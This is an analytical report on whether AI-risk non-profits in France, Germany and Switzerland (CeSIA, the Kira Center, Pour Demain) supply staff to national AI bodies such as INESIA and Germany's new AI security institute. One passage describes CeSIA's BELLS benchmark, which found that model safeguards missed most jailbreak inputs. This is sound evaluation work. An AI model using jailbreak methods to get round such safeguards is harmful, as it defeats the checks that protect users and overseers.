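# National AI risk NGOs in France, Germany and Switzerland as a source of staff for national governments

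## What the organisations do and what being a feeder would mean

A national AI risk NGO is a non-profit that works on severe risks from advanced AI and addresses a national government, whether or not it also works in Brussels. These risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that escape human control. The main examples in France, Germany and Switzerland are the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris, the Kira Center in Berlin, and Pour Demain in Bern and Brussels.

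The three states have taken on new AI work. France launched a national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) in early 2025. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up such an institute (DE-AISI). The Swiss administration is preparing an AI bill. This work requires staff who understand advanced models and can work inside a ministry or agency. The NGOs are one possible source of such staff. An organisation is a feeder if its staff or students regularly go on to government jobs, helped by skills, contacts or standing they gained at the organisation.

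The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, creates work for both the European Commission's AI Office and authorities in each member state. Someone who leaves a Paris NGO for the AI Office has entered public service but has not joined the French state. Switzerland is not in the EU, so a Bern organisation that lobbies in Brussels is not lobbying its own government.

### The organisations

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French association that had spent two years teaching AI safety to students. CeSIA's launch announcement dates the organisation's creation to March 2024, but its founders' appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, gives May 2024. One founder explained there that EffiSciences was still CeSIA's legal structure. At the launch, CeSIA described its mission as spreading a culture of AI safety through education and information, with policy work as the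 most recent addition. Two years later, its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* presents CeSIA as an independent think tank for preventing major AI risks.

CeSIA's director, Segerie (2026), divides its work in his CV into three tracks: a French track, which includes influence on the G7, a European track on the AI Act, and an international track on "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross. He does not give the split of hours or money between them. In a recruitment post of May 2026, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, CeSIA also claims to advise decision-makers at the highest levels in France, the EU, the UN and the OECD, but it does not name a French ministry.

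The Kira Center (Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen, centre for AI risks and impacts) is a Berlin think tank set up as a non-profit company. It studies the effects of advanced AI on society, explains the technology to politicians and the public, and runs workshops. Its entry in the federal lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), dates from 2 January 2024. The entry contains three proposals, on the AI Act, a German AI security institute and computing capacity, all directed at the federal level. Even on the AI Act, an EU law, Kira urged the federal government to vote in the EU Council for a draft that placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI. On this evidence, Kira is the most nationally focused of the three organisations. But the register covers only lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so it would not show any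 work Kira does in Brussels.

Pour Demain leans towards European rather than national work. *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*, its advert for a post starting in spring 2026, describes its purpose as research and advocacy for safe AI "within Europe". The advert calls the think tank young but gives no founding year. The new lead was to push for strong implementation of the AI Act, seek EU funding for safer kinds of AI, and coordinate work on the Swiss AI summit expected in 2027. Only the summit is Swiss, and it is an international event. Pour Demain has also worked on domestic issues. Weblaw's *David Marti*, a profile of its AI policy lead, lists a 2023 study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure. That profile describes Pour Demain as a "European think tank", while the OECD's profile, *David Marti*, describes it as a "Swiss think tank", and both labels are fair.

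Other organisations do related work. In France, Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-founded EffiSciences and advises CeSIA. The Berlin think tank interface covers technology policy broadly, including AI. These facts don't establish whether either organisation sends people into government.

### Who could hire them

INESIA cannot be an employer in the ordinary sense. The French government describes it as a federation of existing bodies without a new legal structure, in an announcement reproduced in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*. A recruit would presumably sign with one of the members, such as ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, or LNE, a testing laboratory that claims to have carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems (LNE, 2025). The two offices that steer the institute are also possible employers. One member, the digital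 regulation unit PEReN, answers to three ministers, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025). There are more possible employers outside INESIA, since France has designated at least 16 regulators to enforce the AI Act, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026).

In Germany the interior and digital ministries lead. dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* quotes the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, as wanting world-class experts who can test new models quickly, which fits senior researchers better than people fresh from a course. The DE-AISI has since begun work in Berlin. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, its initial core comes from two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). The BNetzA also needs AI staff to coordinate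 enforcement of the AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

Switzerland has no comparable institute. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* sets out how work on AI is divided among several offices, most of which also handle many other subjects.

| State | Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) | Steers INESIA on behalf of the Prime Minister |
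| France | Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) | Steers INESIA from within the economy ministry |
| France | ANSSI | Cybersecurity agency; INESIA member |
| France | Inria | Research institute for digital science; INESIA member |
| France | LNE | Metrology and testing laboratory; INESIA member |
| France | PEReN | Digital regulation unit shared by several ministries; INESIA member |
| Germany | Digital ministry | Leads on the DE-AISI with the interior ministry |
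| Germany | Interior ministry | Leads on the DE-AISI with the digital ministry |
| Germany | BSI | Handles security: protection of AI systems from attack and misuse |
| Germany | BNetzA | Handles safety: unintended failures of AI systems |
| Switzerland | Federal Chancellery | Runs the strategy for AI use in the administration, and its contact point |
| Switzerland | Federal Office of Justice | Drafts the AI bill |
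| Switzerland | Federal Office of Communications | Prepares non-binding measures |
| Switzerland | Directorate of International Law | Handles international AI regulation |
| Switzerland | Federal Statistical Office | Provides data science services |

### Four tests of a feeder

An organisation is a feeder for a national government if it passes all four of these tests:

1. It takes in people who have not worked in government.
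2. It teaches them something that a government needs.
3. A national government body hires them.
4. Their time with the organisation made a difference to the hiring.

The first test excludes organisations that merely recirculate people. If a ministry official spends two years at a think tank and then goes back, the state has regained someone it already had. Small policy organisations risk doing this because they too want people who know how government works. Pour Demain lists earlier roles in national governments or the European Commission as a desired but not essential qualification for its programme lead. CeSIA's founders wrote on Manifund that they struggled to find policy candidates with both deep knowledge of the subject and good connections. An organisation that needs connections has a reason to hire people who already have them. The first test is easiest to pass with students and junior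 staff.

"Something that a government needs" could be a technical skill, such as testing a model's safeguards, but it could also be the ability to turn a vague worry into a legal duty that an agency can enforce, or useful contacts. CeSIA has taught an accredited course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two elite French universities, and has held round tables with ANSSI, LNE and the data protection authority CNIL. Students on the course gain knowledge, and a junior analyst who helps to run the round tables gets to know people at three possible employers. Either the knowledge or the contacts can satisfy the second test, but only if they match what the state is recruiting for. A course in technical AI safety may do little for someone whose job will be to draft answers to parliamentary questions.

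The unit of evidence for hiring is a placement, which means a documented move by a named person from an NGO or its course into a government post. Contract work does not count, so Segerie's role as an official evaluator for the EU AI Office from 2026 to 2028 is not a placement. He does this work in a consortium with three other organisations and remains director of CeSIA. A job at the AI Office would not count as a national placement either, although it would be good evidence that an NGO is a feeder to Brussels.

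One placement does not make an organisation a feeder either, because the definition requires regular placements. What counts as regular must depend on the organisation's size. CeSIA has a team of seven, according to Segerie. If one of them left for a ministry every second year, that would be a high rate for CeSIA, even though the number would be negligible for the French state.

The fourth test is the hardest because it requires knowing what would have happened without the NGO. For example, if a mathematics graduate of ENS Paris-Saclay attends CeSIA's seminar and later joins PEReN, PEReN might well have hired them anyway. The university had already selected the student for ability, and an interest in public service may explain both the choice of course and the choice of job. Segerie writes that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers "through CeSIA and ML4Good"; ML4Good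 is a ten-day training camp that he founded. "Through" implies that the programmes caused these moves, which a count of former participants cannot show. A recruiter's statement that the training mattered would be better evidence, as would a post whose requirements the person could not have met before the training. With enough cases, one could compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

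### Activities that look like feeding

Three other activities bring NGOs and governments together, and each could pass for a feeder at a glance.

Advising officials can give an NGO influence over government, but it does not supply government with staff. In March 2025 Kira sent its paper on an AI security institute to the Chancellery and three federal ministries. If the government adopted every recommendation in it, Kira would have had great influence without supplying any staff. Advice can still lead to placements indirectly, since it gives an NGO's staff contacts and standing that may later help them get government jobs.

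Teaching serving officials adds to the state's expertise, and CeSIA's founding plan included support for policymakers as well as training for researchers and engineers. But an official who attends a workshop and returns to the same job already worked for the government, so neither the first test nor the third applies.

People also move from the state to the NGOs. David Marti worked at the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment before he joined Pour Demain. Anton Leicht, one of Kira's three registered lobbyists, was a research assistant to a member of the Bundestag until December 2022, which is parliamentary rather than ministerial work. Such moves take experience from the state to the NGOs, at least for a time.

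### What the evidence can and cannot show

Policy records, such as position papers and lobby entries, show an NGO's access, meaning whom it met and what it asked for. At most, they support the part of the second test that concerns contacts and standing. Hiring rules determine whether an outsider can enter, and on what terms. If a post is open only to career officials (permanent civil servants), training at an NGO cannot lead directly to it. If the rules allow outsiders in, a route exists, but it may never have been used.

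Job adverts are evidence on the first two tests, because an NGO's adverts show whether it wants newcomers or veterans and a ministry's show what the state thinks it needs. The content of the training is also evidence on the second test. The number of people trained sets an upper limit for the third, since an organisation cannot place more people than it trains. Only career histories are direct evidence of hiring, and even a well-documented one usually cannot settle the fourth test, because a CV lists jobs in order but does not give the reasons for them.

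Public sources are also incomplete. In the German lobby register, Kira had to disclose Leicht's earlier post in parliament, but the entry has no field for where a departing employee goes next. Ministry websites need not name junior officials. An NGO may lose touch with its former students and not know where they work. Lists of alumni employers are selective too, but a ministry's absence from one is stronger evidence than a gap in the other sources. Segerie names six employers of former participants, including the EU AI Office but no national ministry, and a director who wants to show his organisation's reach would have good reason to mention a ministry if he knew of a case.

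Finding no placements on public pages is also stronger evidence against a steady flow of staff than against a single move, which could still have gone unreported. Suppose each placement had a 50% chance of appearing on those pages, independently of the others. A single placement would then go unreported half the time, but five would all go unreported only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 20%, all five would go unreported about a third of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate of disclosure.

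Staff have also had little time to move. CeSIA dates from 2024 and INESIA from early 2025. Germany decided on the DE-AISI only in June 2026, and its first core staff were at work by early August, according to a digital ministry spokesperson cited by the Institute for Law & AI. Anyone who moved from Kira to the German institute would have been there for a few months at most.

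## France: advice on the national AI evaluation institute

CeSIA has held round tables with two of the four bodies that make up INESIA, and it claims to have advised the French government on creating the institute. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from CeSIA itself.

### CeSIA's contacts with public bodies

CeSIA held the round tables, called the Turing Dialogues, in the run-up to the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted in February 2025. The participants included the OECD and the French AI developer Mistral AI, as well as ANSSI, LNE and CNIL. CeSIA says that the series was an official side event of the summit and that CeSIA staff presented AI risks at many participants' headquarters. CeSIA does not name the officials who came, so they could have been anyone from communications staff to the engineers who now test models for INESIA.

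CeSIA's claim about the institute is larger and vaguer. It wrote before the summit that it was advising the government on establishing a national AI evaluation laboratory, but named no ministry, date or document. It also claimed close links with LNE, which it expected to set up the new body. LNE instead became one of four members, and the government put two other offices in charge. The plan may have changed after CeSIA wrote, or CeSIA may have known only LNE's side of it. The government named no outside adviser in its announcement, as Decideo reproduced it, but governments rarely credit advisers in press releases.

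In a November 2024 interview with Techniques de l'Ingénieur, *Il faut bien avoir à l’esprit que les IA ne sont pas*, CeSIA's director, Segerie, was asked about CeSIA's mission. He listed research, teaching and awareness-raising, and mentioned the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but did not mention the French institute. This fits a modest advisory role better than a central one, although his answer may not have covered everything CeSIA did.

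CeSIA also contributed to an expert consultation for the summit and says the final report to the organisers cited its contribution 11 times. It is hard to tell whether 11 is a lot without knowing the number of contributors and the total number of citations. The citations would show that the people who wrote up the consultation found CeSIA's text useful, but not that a ministry acted on it.

In spring 2026, while France held the G7 presidency, CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum, which runs a yearly conference on international cooperation, consulted public and philanthropic funders about research on AI safety and cybersecurity. This later project is better documented than the round tables, the advice, the links with LNE and the citations, for which CeSIA is the only source. The questionnaire, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026), is public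 and carries both organisations' names. The deadline was 19 May, ten days before a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris, and the organisers promised results that would inform discussions among G7 digital ministries. They described the consultation as "in line with" France's G7 ambitions but did not claim that a ministry had commissioned it.

In it, Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA also asked funders whether policy fellowships, or secondments of researchers to government agencies, would help turn research into policy. So the two organisations had at least thought of putting researchers into government as something a funder could pay for, but they did not offer a scheme of their own.

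### How the government built INESIA

The idea of a French evaluation institute is older than CeSIA. In January 2024, two months before the date CeSIA gives for its own creation, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024) called for an AI evaluation centre within the year. The paper proposed that the centre first bring together existing bodies and later become an authority under its own law. Institut Montaigne, a large Paris think tank, had made similar recommendations in April 2023. The paper's author, Milo Rignell, later joined CeSIA's board, when he was working at the company LightOn. He is a link between the two organisations, but he did not move into government.

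In May 2024 France also signed the Seoul Declaration, which committed its signatories to a network of national institutes for testing AI. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) presents INESIA as a step in line with the declaration. France therefore already had a published blueprint and an international commitment when CeSIA gave its advice. CeSIA may have influenced details of the design, but the government would very probably have created a similar institute without CeSIA's advice.

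The government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, days before the summit. It took the first of Institut Montaigne's two steps by joining up ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN, but did not take the second, which was to create a new legal entity. LNE and Inria had already agreed on a joint programme for AI evaluation a few days after the Seoul Declaration. The institute closely follows existing lines of authority, according to LeMagIT. It is steered by the SGDSN, which was already ANSSI's parent body, and the DGE, which already handled PEReN's administration and finances. Britain and the United States instead each gave a single department or agency the task of setting up an institute. INESIA mainly gives advisory opinions.

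An outsider therefore has to get a job at a member body or a steering office, each of which has its own work and recruits in its own way. The government announced that INESIA would bring together researchers and engineers "from" the four members, so the first people to work for it were already on a public payroll. LNE mentions support from France 2030, the state's investment plan, but doesn't give the amount or the number of posts.

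Among CeSIA's contacts, ANSSI and LNE can hire people for INESIA work, but CNIL is not a member of the institute. CeSIA's launch post does not list Inria or PEReN among the round tables' participants, though the list ends in "etc.". The round tables may therefore have brought CeSIA's staff into contact with only half of the institute's members.

### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

About a year after the launch, INESIA published a roadmap of eleven projects. LeMagIT describes four that support regulation and three on systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The remaining four fall under performance and reliability or a strand of shared work, which LeMagIT describes without separating the projects. The last column of the table is a judgement based on these descriptions and does not come from the roadmap.

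| Group | Work | Bodies named | Need for knowledge of severe AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Evaluation tools for the national regulators that enforce the AI Act | None | Low |
| Support for regulation | Quarterly meetings on changes in how the AI Act applies | DGE | Low |
| Support for regulation | Open-source library for testing detectors of AI-generated content | ANSSI, PEReN, Viginum (the agency against foreign online interference) | Low |
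| Support for regulation | SEPIA, methods for testing the security of AI systems and AI-based security products | ANSSI (lead), Inria, LNE, with outside laboratories and the defence ministry's AI agency | Medium; mostly cybersecurity |
| Systemic risks | Independent evidence on systemic risks | None | High |
| Systemic risks | Evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves | None | High |
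| Systemic risks | France's role in the international network of AI safety institutes | None | High, along with diplomatic skill |
| Performance and reliability | Open competitions on specific evaluation tasks | None | Depends on the tasks |
| Shared work | Research monitoring, yearly scientific days, common software and hardware for evaluations | None | Medium |

So three of the eleven projects clearly need people who understand severe risks. The first responds to a gap that LeMagIT points out: outsiders generally have to rely on developers' claims about models' offensive cyber capabilities and the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats they pose. INESIA's members want to identify the most relevant research, assess methods for reducing these risks and build test datasets.

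CeSIA has done work of this kind with BELLS, a benchmark that tests safeguards, the monitoring systems that developers put around a model to catch misuse. Every safeguard that CeSIA tested performed badly on at least one set of jailbreaks (inputs designed to get round a model's restrictions), with detection rates below 34.2%. An engineer who helped to build BELLS would have relevant experience for the project on systemic risks. CeSIA therefore partly meets the second test of a feeder, teaching something that a government needs, but only for its few technical researchers. The project on the international network is the closest match for the policy staff who ran the round tables, because CeSIA published a comparison of AI safety institutes on the OECD's website.

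Demand for such skills grew during 2026. In November, Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, said that few experts had foreseen how fast systemic risks would accelerate. According to Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau*, he wants France to have its own test benches, because developers will share information only with evaluators who have something to offer them. He also called for easier exchange between the public, private, scientific and political worlds. That is encouraging for NGO staff, but he was setting out research priorities and announced no recruitment.

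Several things limit how many jobs will follow. LeMagIT found no public dates for the roadmap's most important results, and the roadmap names no lead body for its three projects on systemic risks, so applicants cannot tell which member will need people or when. Some of the work will also go to private firms. Outside auditors are to carry out the penetration tests that SEPIA develops, and LNE is working with two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, to assess the cyber risks of advanced models for the European Commission's AI Office, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. A specialist could therefore do INESIA-related work as a consultant without joining the state. The July 2026 agreement between Paris and Berlin to coordinate their institutes also leaves the number of jobs unclear, because the two governments specified neither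 projects nor money, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026).

### The case for speed

CeSIA wants to be heard by a government whose main message on AI has been to go faster. At the February 2025 summit, President Emmanuel Macron promised a "Notre-Dame" strategy for building data centres and attracting investment, modelled on the special commission with wide powers that sped up the rebuilding of the Paris cathedral. He announced 109 billion euros of investment from the United Arab Emirates, North American funds and French companies, according to Swissinfo's *Macron pede “reação” europeia na cúpula sobre IA de Paris*. The state itself invested 1.1 billion euros in the 2023–2025 phase of the national AI strategy to spread AI through the economy, according to an official report on the public information site Vie publique.

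Open models are a second point of disagreement. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how people use it. In its launch post, CeSIA worried that France's strong advocacy of open-source AI would make misuse easier and control harder. Supporters argue that companies should be able to adapt models to their own needs and add their own protections. Mistral made this case in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, ranked it last of nine developers for risk management. The company objected that the ranking penalised open-weight models. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* notes that three Chinese companies that also publish many open-weight models finished higher, so such a penalty may not explain the whole result. Mistral had also not answered the non-profit's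 questionnaire, which may have lowered its score.

Mistral matters to this dispute because it is the French company that the government hopes will compete with American and Chinese rivals. The government therefore sees a rule that slows Mistral down as harmful to French industry, whether or not the rule improves safety.

The third disagreement is over the EU's AI Act. CeSIA criticised France for backing the Digital Omnibus, an EU law that postpones the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses. The postponement became law in July 2026 and moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The separate rules for general-purpose models, which are closer to CeSIA's main concerns, had already taken effect, so CeSIA and the government disagree less on this point than the criticism suggests.

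### The OpinionWay poll

CeSIA commissioned a poll from the French company OpinionWay to try to show that the public was on its side, and published the results in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* before the G7 ministerial meeting of 29 May 2026. Only 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. When asked what should guide AI above all, 62% chose "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% chose "performance and innovation". Most worried that AI could help design chemical or biological weapons (78%) and that people could lose control of some AI systems (75%).

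CeSIA's article does not give the poll's sample size, interview dates or full question wording. If OpinionWay interviewed about 1,000 people, a common size for a national poll, the sampling error on the 42% figure would be about three percentage points either way. Chance could not then explain the gap between 42% and 8%, but the choice of questions could explain part of it. Safety, rights and ethics are an appealing combination to offer as an alternative to performance and innovation, and the organisation that paid for the poll campaigns for stricter rules.

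The headline also leaves out half of the respondents. 8% want to accelerate and 42% want to slow down sharply or pause, but CeSIA does not report what the other 50% answered. They may be content with the present pace, want a slight slowdown, or have no opinion. The figures support the claim that few French people want more speed, but they do not show that a majority wants to slow down.

### Whether public criticism costs access

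CeSIA used the poll to criticise the president by name, contrasting the results with his promise at the 2025 summit that France would accelerate. It saw "a considerable gap" between citizens' views and political action. An organisation that does this might lose its invitations, but it might also become more useful to officials, who need to know what critics will say and may prefer to hear it early.

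The timing gives some evidence against a general exclusion of CeSIA. It had already criticised France's position on open-source AI in the launch post that announced the official side event of the summit. In May 2026 it attacked the government's line while running a consultation meant for G7 ministries. Its partner in that consultation was the Paris Peace Forum, which shows that an established French organisation was willing to work with CeSIA, but this is weaker evidence than an invitation from a ministry would be. There is no documented meeting with a named ministry after the poll to compare with the earlier round tables.

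By the autumn, the government had moved closer to CeSIA on severe risks. On 14 October Macron held a defence council on AI, the format in which he decides on nuclear deterrence and intelligence. The SGDSN, which helps to steer INESIA, prepares these councils, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. In November he said that children, democracy and national security were at stake, and spoke of "the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI", as quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

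On 9 November he also brought together governments, AI companies and researchers behind a joint text, the Paris Call for AI security. The signatories promised better reporting of serious incidents and independent evaluations that cover loss of control and biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. The policymakers among them promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). CeSIA's poll had tested support for independent audits, incident reporting, stronger liability and international red lines. The Paris Call includes much weaker versions of the first three. CeSIA wanted audits and reporting to be mandatory, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the Élysée announced neither a timetable nor sanctions.

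CeSIA may have had no part in this shift. Governments had plenty of other reasons to worry by then, above all the cyber capabilities of the newest American models. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the researcher Yoshua Bengio among the participants. It also mentions "representatives of civil society" without naming them, so CeSIA may or may not have been among them.

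Macron kept arguing for speed after the shift. On 2 December 2026 he hosted Mistral and seven other large European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, and said Europeans had "no other choice than to accelerate", according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). The next day he told a business audience that France needed "permanent acceleration", according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). As of December, the government wants both security checks on the most advanced models and faster growth for European ones. CeSIA could help with the checks while opposing the push for speed.

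Its criticism probably matters more in some offices than in others. The SGDSN and ANSSI deal with threats to the state, so a candidate who takes severe AI risks seriously should not seem out of place there. The DGE belongs to the economy ministry, which is also responsible for industrial and digital sovereignty, so a record of campaigning against acceleration may be less welcome there. No official has publicly described such a preference, so this is an inference from the offices' missions.

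Being consulted also shows less acceptance than being hired. A ministry can learn from an organisation that disagrees with it, and may invite it for that reason. A new recruit has to carry out the government's policy, which in 2026 included defending the delay to the AI Act. CeSIA's public positions could therefore help it get meetings and still make its staff look like risky hires. The round tables and the consultation only show who was willing to talk to CeSIA, not whether a ministry would hire its staff.

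The next presidential election may change the people involved more than the policy. Sportisse expects the candidates to differ little in the importance they attach to AI, and thinks the main question is how the winner will carry out the plans. But a new president would bring in new ministers and advisers, so CeSIA would have to rebuild some of its contacts.

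## Germany: the campaign for an AI security institute

The Kira Center asked the federal government for an AI security institute almost fifteen months before Germany decided to create the DE-AISI. The institute's purpose matches Kira's request, but the government has not yet granted the requests that would most help outsiders get jobs there. Other causes explain the decision to create the institute better than Kira's campaign does.

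### What Kira asked for

Kira began with a general complaint in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, where Privitera and Leicht (2024) wrote that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities and recruiting top technical talent, while Germany showed far too little of this determination. They thought the need was urgent partly because Germany would soon have to implement the AI Act.

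By March 2025 the complaint had become a proposal for a new institute. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute"), Fox and Leicht (2025) called for it to have at most three tasks: spotting new trends in AI and their political consequences early, advising the federal government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on AI-assisted threats to national security. It would not study AI's general effects on society or write new rules.

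They argued that depending on other countries was risky. Britain and the United States already had institutes that tested advanced models before release, but Germany could not be sure that they would share their findings in time, especially findings that mainly concerned British or American interests. Even a willing partner would want a contact in the German government who could judge the information and act on it. The EU's AI Office could not do this work because it has no mandate for national security.

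The AI Office is also a regulator, and Fox and Leicht thought AI companies would more readily trust a body that only gives advice. They therefore wanted a clear division of labour between the institute and the BNetzA, which was due to supervise the AI Act in Germany. They proposed a company owned by the federal government, like the innovation agency SPRIND, so that the institute could act fast and compete for international experts. As a guide to cost, they cited Britain's plan to spend about 60 million euros a year.

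In its lobby register entry for the proposal, Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kira requests an exemption from the Besserstellungsverbot, the rule that limits pay in federally funded bodies, and, at a later stage, access to classified material. Neither request appears in the article. The current version of the entry dates from 30 June 2026, three weeks after the government's decision, so Kira may have added these requests late.

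Kira sent the article to the Foreign Office, the Chancellery, the ministry for digital affairs and transport, and the economy ministry on 17 March 2025, the day it appeared. Fox and Leicht addressed their demands to "the new federal government", but the old government was still in office, three weeks after the parliamentary election. The new government then created a separate digital ministry, which now leads on the DE-AISI together with the interior ministry. Kira's list of recipients does not include the interior ministry, but it covers only this article, and Kira may have approached the ministry in some other way. Officials may never have read the article, since the entry records only that Kira sent it.

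### The government's steps

Four months later, the new government still gave no sign of planning an institute. Members of the far-right AfD asked it 30 questions about AI systems that act autonomously, including whether it would set up a central testing body for systems that can modify themselves. The government referred them to the planned law on market surveillance under the AI Act and left unforeseen risks from general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office (Bundesregierung, 2025).

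It also interpreted loosely what states had agreed at the Seoul summit of May 2024, taking the planned international cooperation on AI safety to cover research programmes and regulators as well as dedicated institutes. On that reading, Germany could take part without an institute of its own. Nobody had asked directly about an AI safety institute, so the reply does not prove that no plan existed, though the government had an obvious opportunity to mention one.

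The National Security Council made the decision on 8 June 2026. The governing coalition had created the council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, the year before. According to dpa-AFX, the institute would start as a "virtual institution" using the staff and structures of the BSI and the BNetzA, and the government would look for a site later.

On 31 August the two lead ministries announced that the institute had started work in Berlin under the name AISI Deutschland. According to dpa-AFX, its job is to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, advise the government, and work with European and transatlantic partners on common standards. Pralle and colleagues say that a second phase will expand its subject matter and capacity, but that its legal form, the exact limits of its mandate and the location of the second phase are still undecided.

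In late September, nobody had yet been chosen to lead the institute, according to dpa's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. A month later, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding. No director is named in press coverage up to mid-November.

It is also unclear from the 2027 federal budget whether the institute has money. Parliament was still negotiating the budget when the news site netzpolitik.org searched it for AI spending. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* ("Federal government conceals AI spending") reports that only three of more than 80 items in the digital ministry's section mention AI in their titles. The institute has no visible budget line, but money for it could be in a broader item or in the budgets of the BSI and the BNetzA. The press has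 reported no vacancies, but the two agencies may recruit for the institute under their own names and on their own job pages.

### Request and result

| Point | Kira's request | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | No regulation | The government describes the institute as non-regulatory |
| Relation to the BNetzA | Clear division of labour | The BNetzA is one of the two agencies in the first core |
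| Tasks | Spot trends, advise the government, research threats | Assess models, advise the government, work on international standards |
| Scope | National security only | Mainly cybersecurity at first, with a wider mandate to follow |
| Legal form | Company owned by the federal government | Undecided |
| Pay | Exemption from the federal pay rule | No exemption announced |
| Classified material | Access at a later stage | Nothing announced |
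| Money | About 60 million euros a year | No published figure |
| International role | Membership of the network of AI safety institutes | Contact with the French and British institutes and the AI Office; membership intended |

The government and Kira broadly agree on the institute's purpose but differ, at least for now, on how to organise it. Kira wanted a new body at a distance from the BNetzA, but the government gave the BNetzA half of the work. The government has neither accepted nor rejected Kira's proposals on legal form, pay, classified material and funding.

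The points of agreement are weak evidence of Kira's influence. The British institute already advised its government and tested AI models without regulating them, and Wildberger, the digital minister, named it as an example to follow. Anyone who copied it would have arrived at much the same list. Stronger evidence would be a more unusual feature taken from Kira's paper. The closest is the company modelled on SPRIND, but the government has not chosen it, and Kira is no longer its only advocate. Pralle and colleagues also recommend a federally owned company, and they report that Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants similar freedom over pay. Kira proposed this form in March 2025, but it would have to share the credit if the government chose it.

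### Why the government acted

Officially, the decision implements the commitment that Germany made in Seoul. Bitkom (2026) used the same commitment to argue for the institute in its position paper. But the commitment was two years old by June 2026, and in July 2025 the government still considered it compatible with having no institute. The commitment can explain why Germany was expected to act at some point, but not the timing.

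Claude Mythos explains the timing better. This model from the American company Anthropic found security holes in software, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades, and the German government at first had no access to it. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the planned institute gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system. The aim of the decision also fits this explanation. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, it was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. When Wildberger explained what the new experts would do, he gave Mythos as an example of a model they should test.

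The episode also made Kira's argument about dependence look stronger. Fox and Leicht had worried that foreign governments might hold back their findings, and here a foreign company controlled access to the model itself. In late October, after the decision, the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had still not run its own tests, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*.

Others besides Kira asked for an institute. Fox and Leicht cite an open letter in which well-known German AI researchers called for one. Another group of researchers proposed a broader design in October 2025, according to Pralle and colleagues. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, also wanted an institute, to prepare the country for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its entry in the Lobbyregister, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), is dated 29 June 2026, three weeks after the government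 had decided to create an institute. The association may have lobbied before it filed the entry, so the register's dates are weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

The institute's first phase looks like something two ministries put together quickly from agencies they already had. It would probably look more like Kira's design if officials had used Kira's proposal. dpa-AFX's reports on the decision and the launch mention neither Kira nor any other outside adviser. Kira could still plausibly have had some influence, because officials may use an existing proposal when a problem suddenly becomes urgent, and Kira's had been in circulation for more than a year.

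Kira probably helped make the idea familiar in Berlin, but Germany would very likely have created an institute without Kira. A government paper that drew on Kira's text, or an official who credited it, would be a reason to think otherwise.

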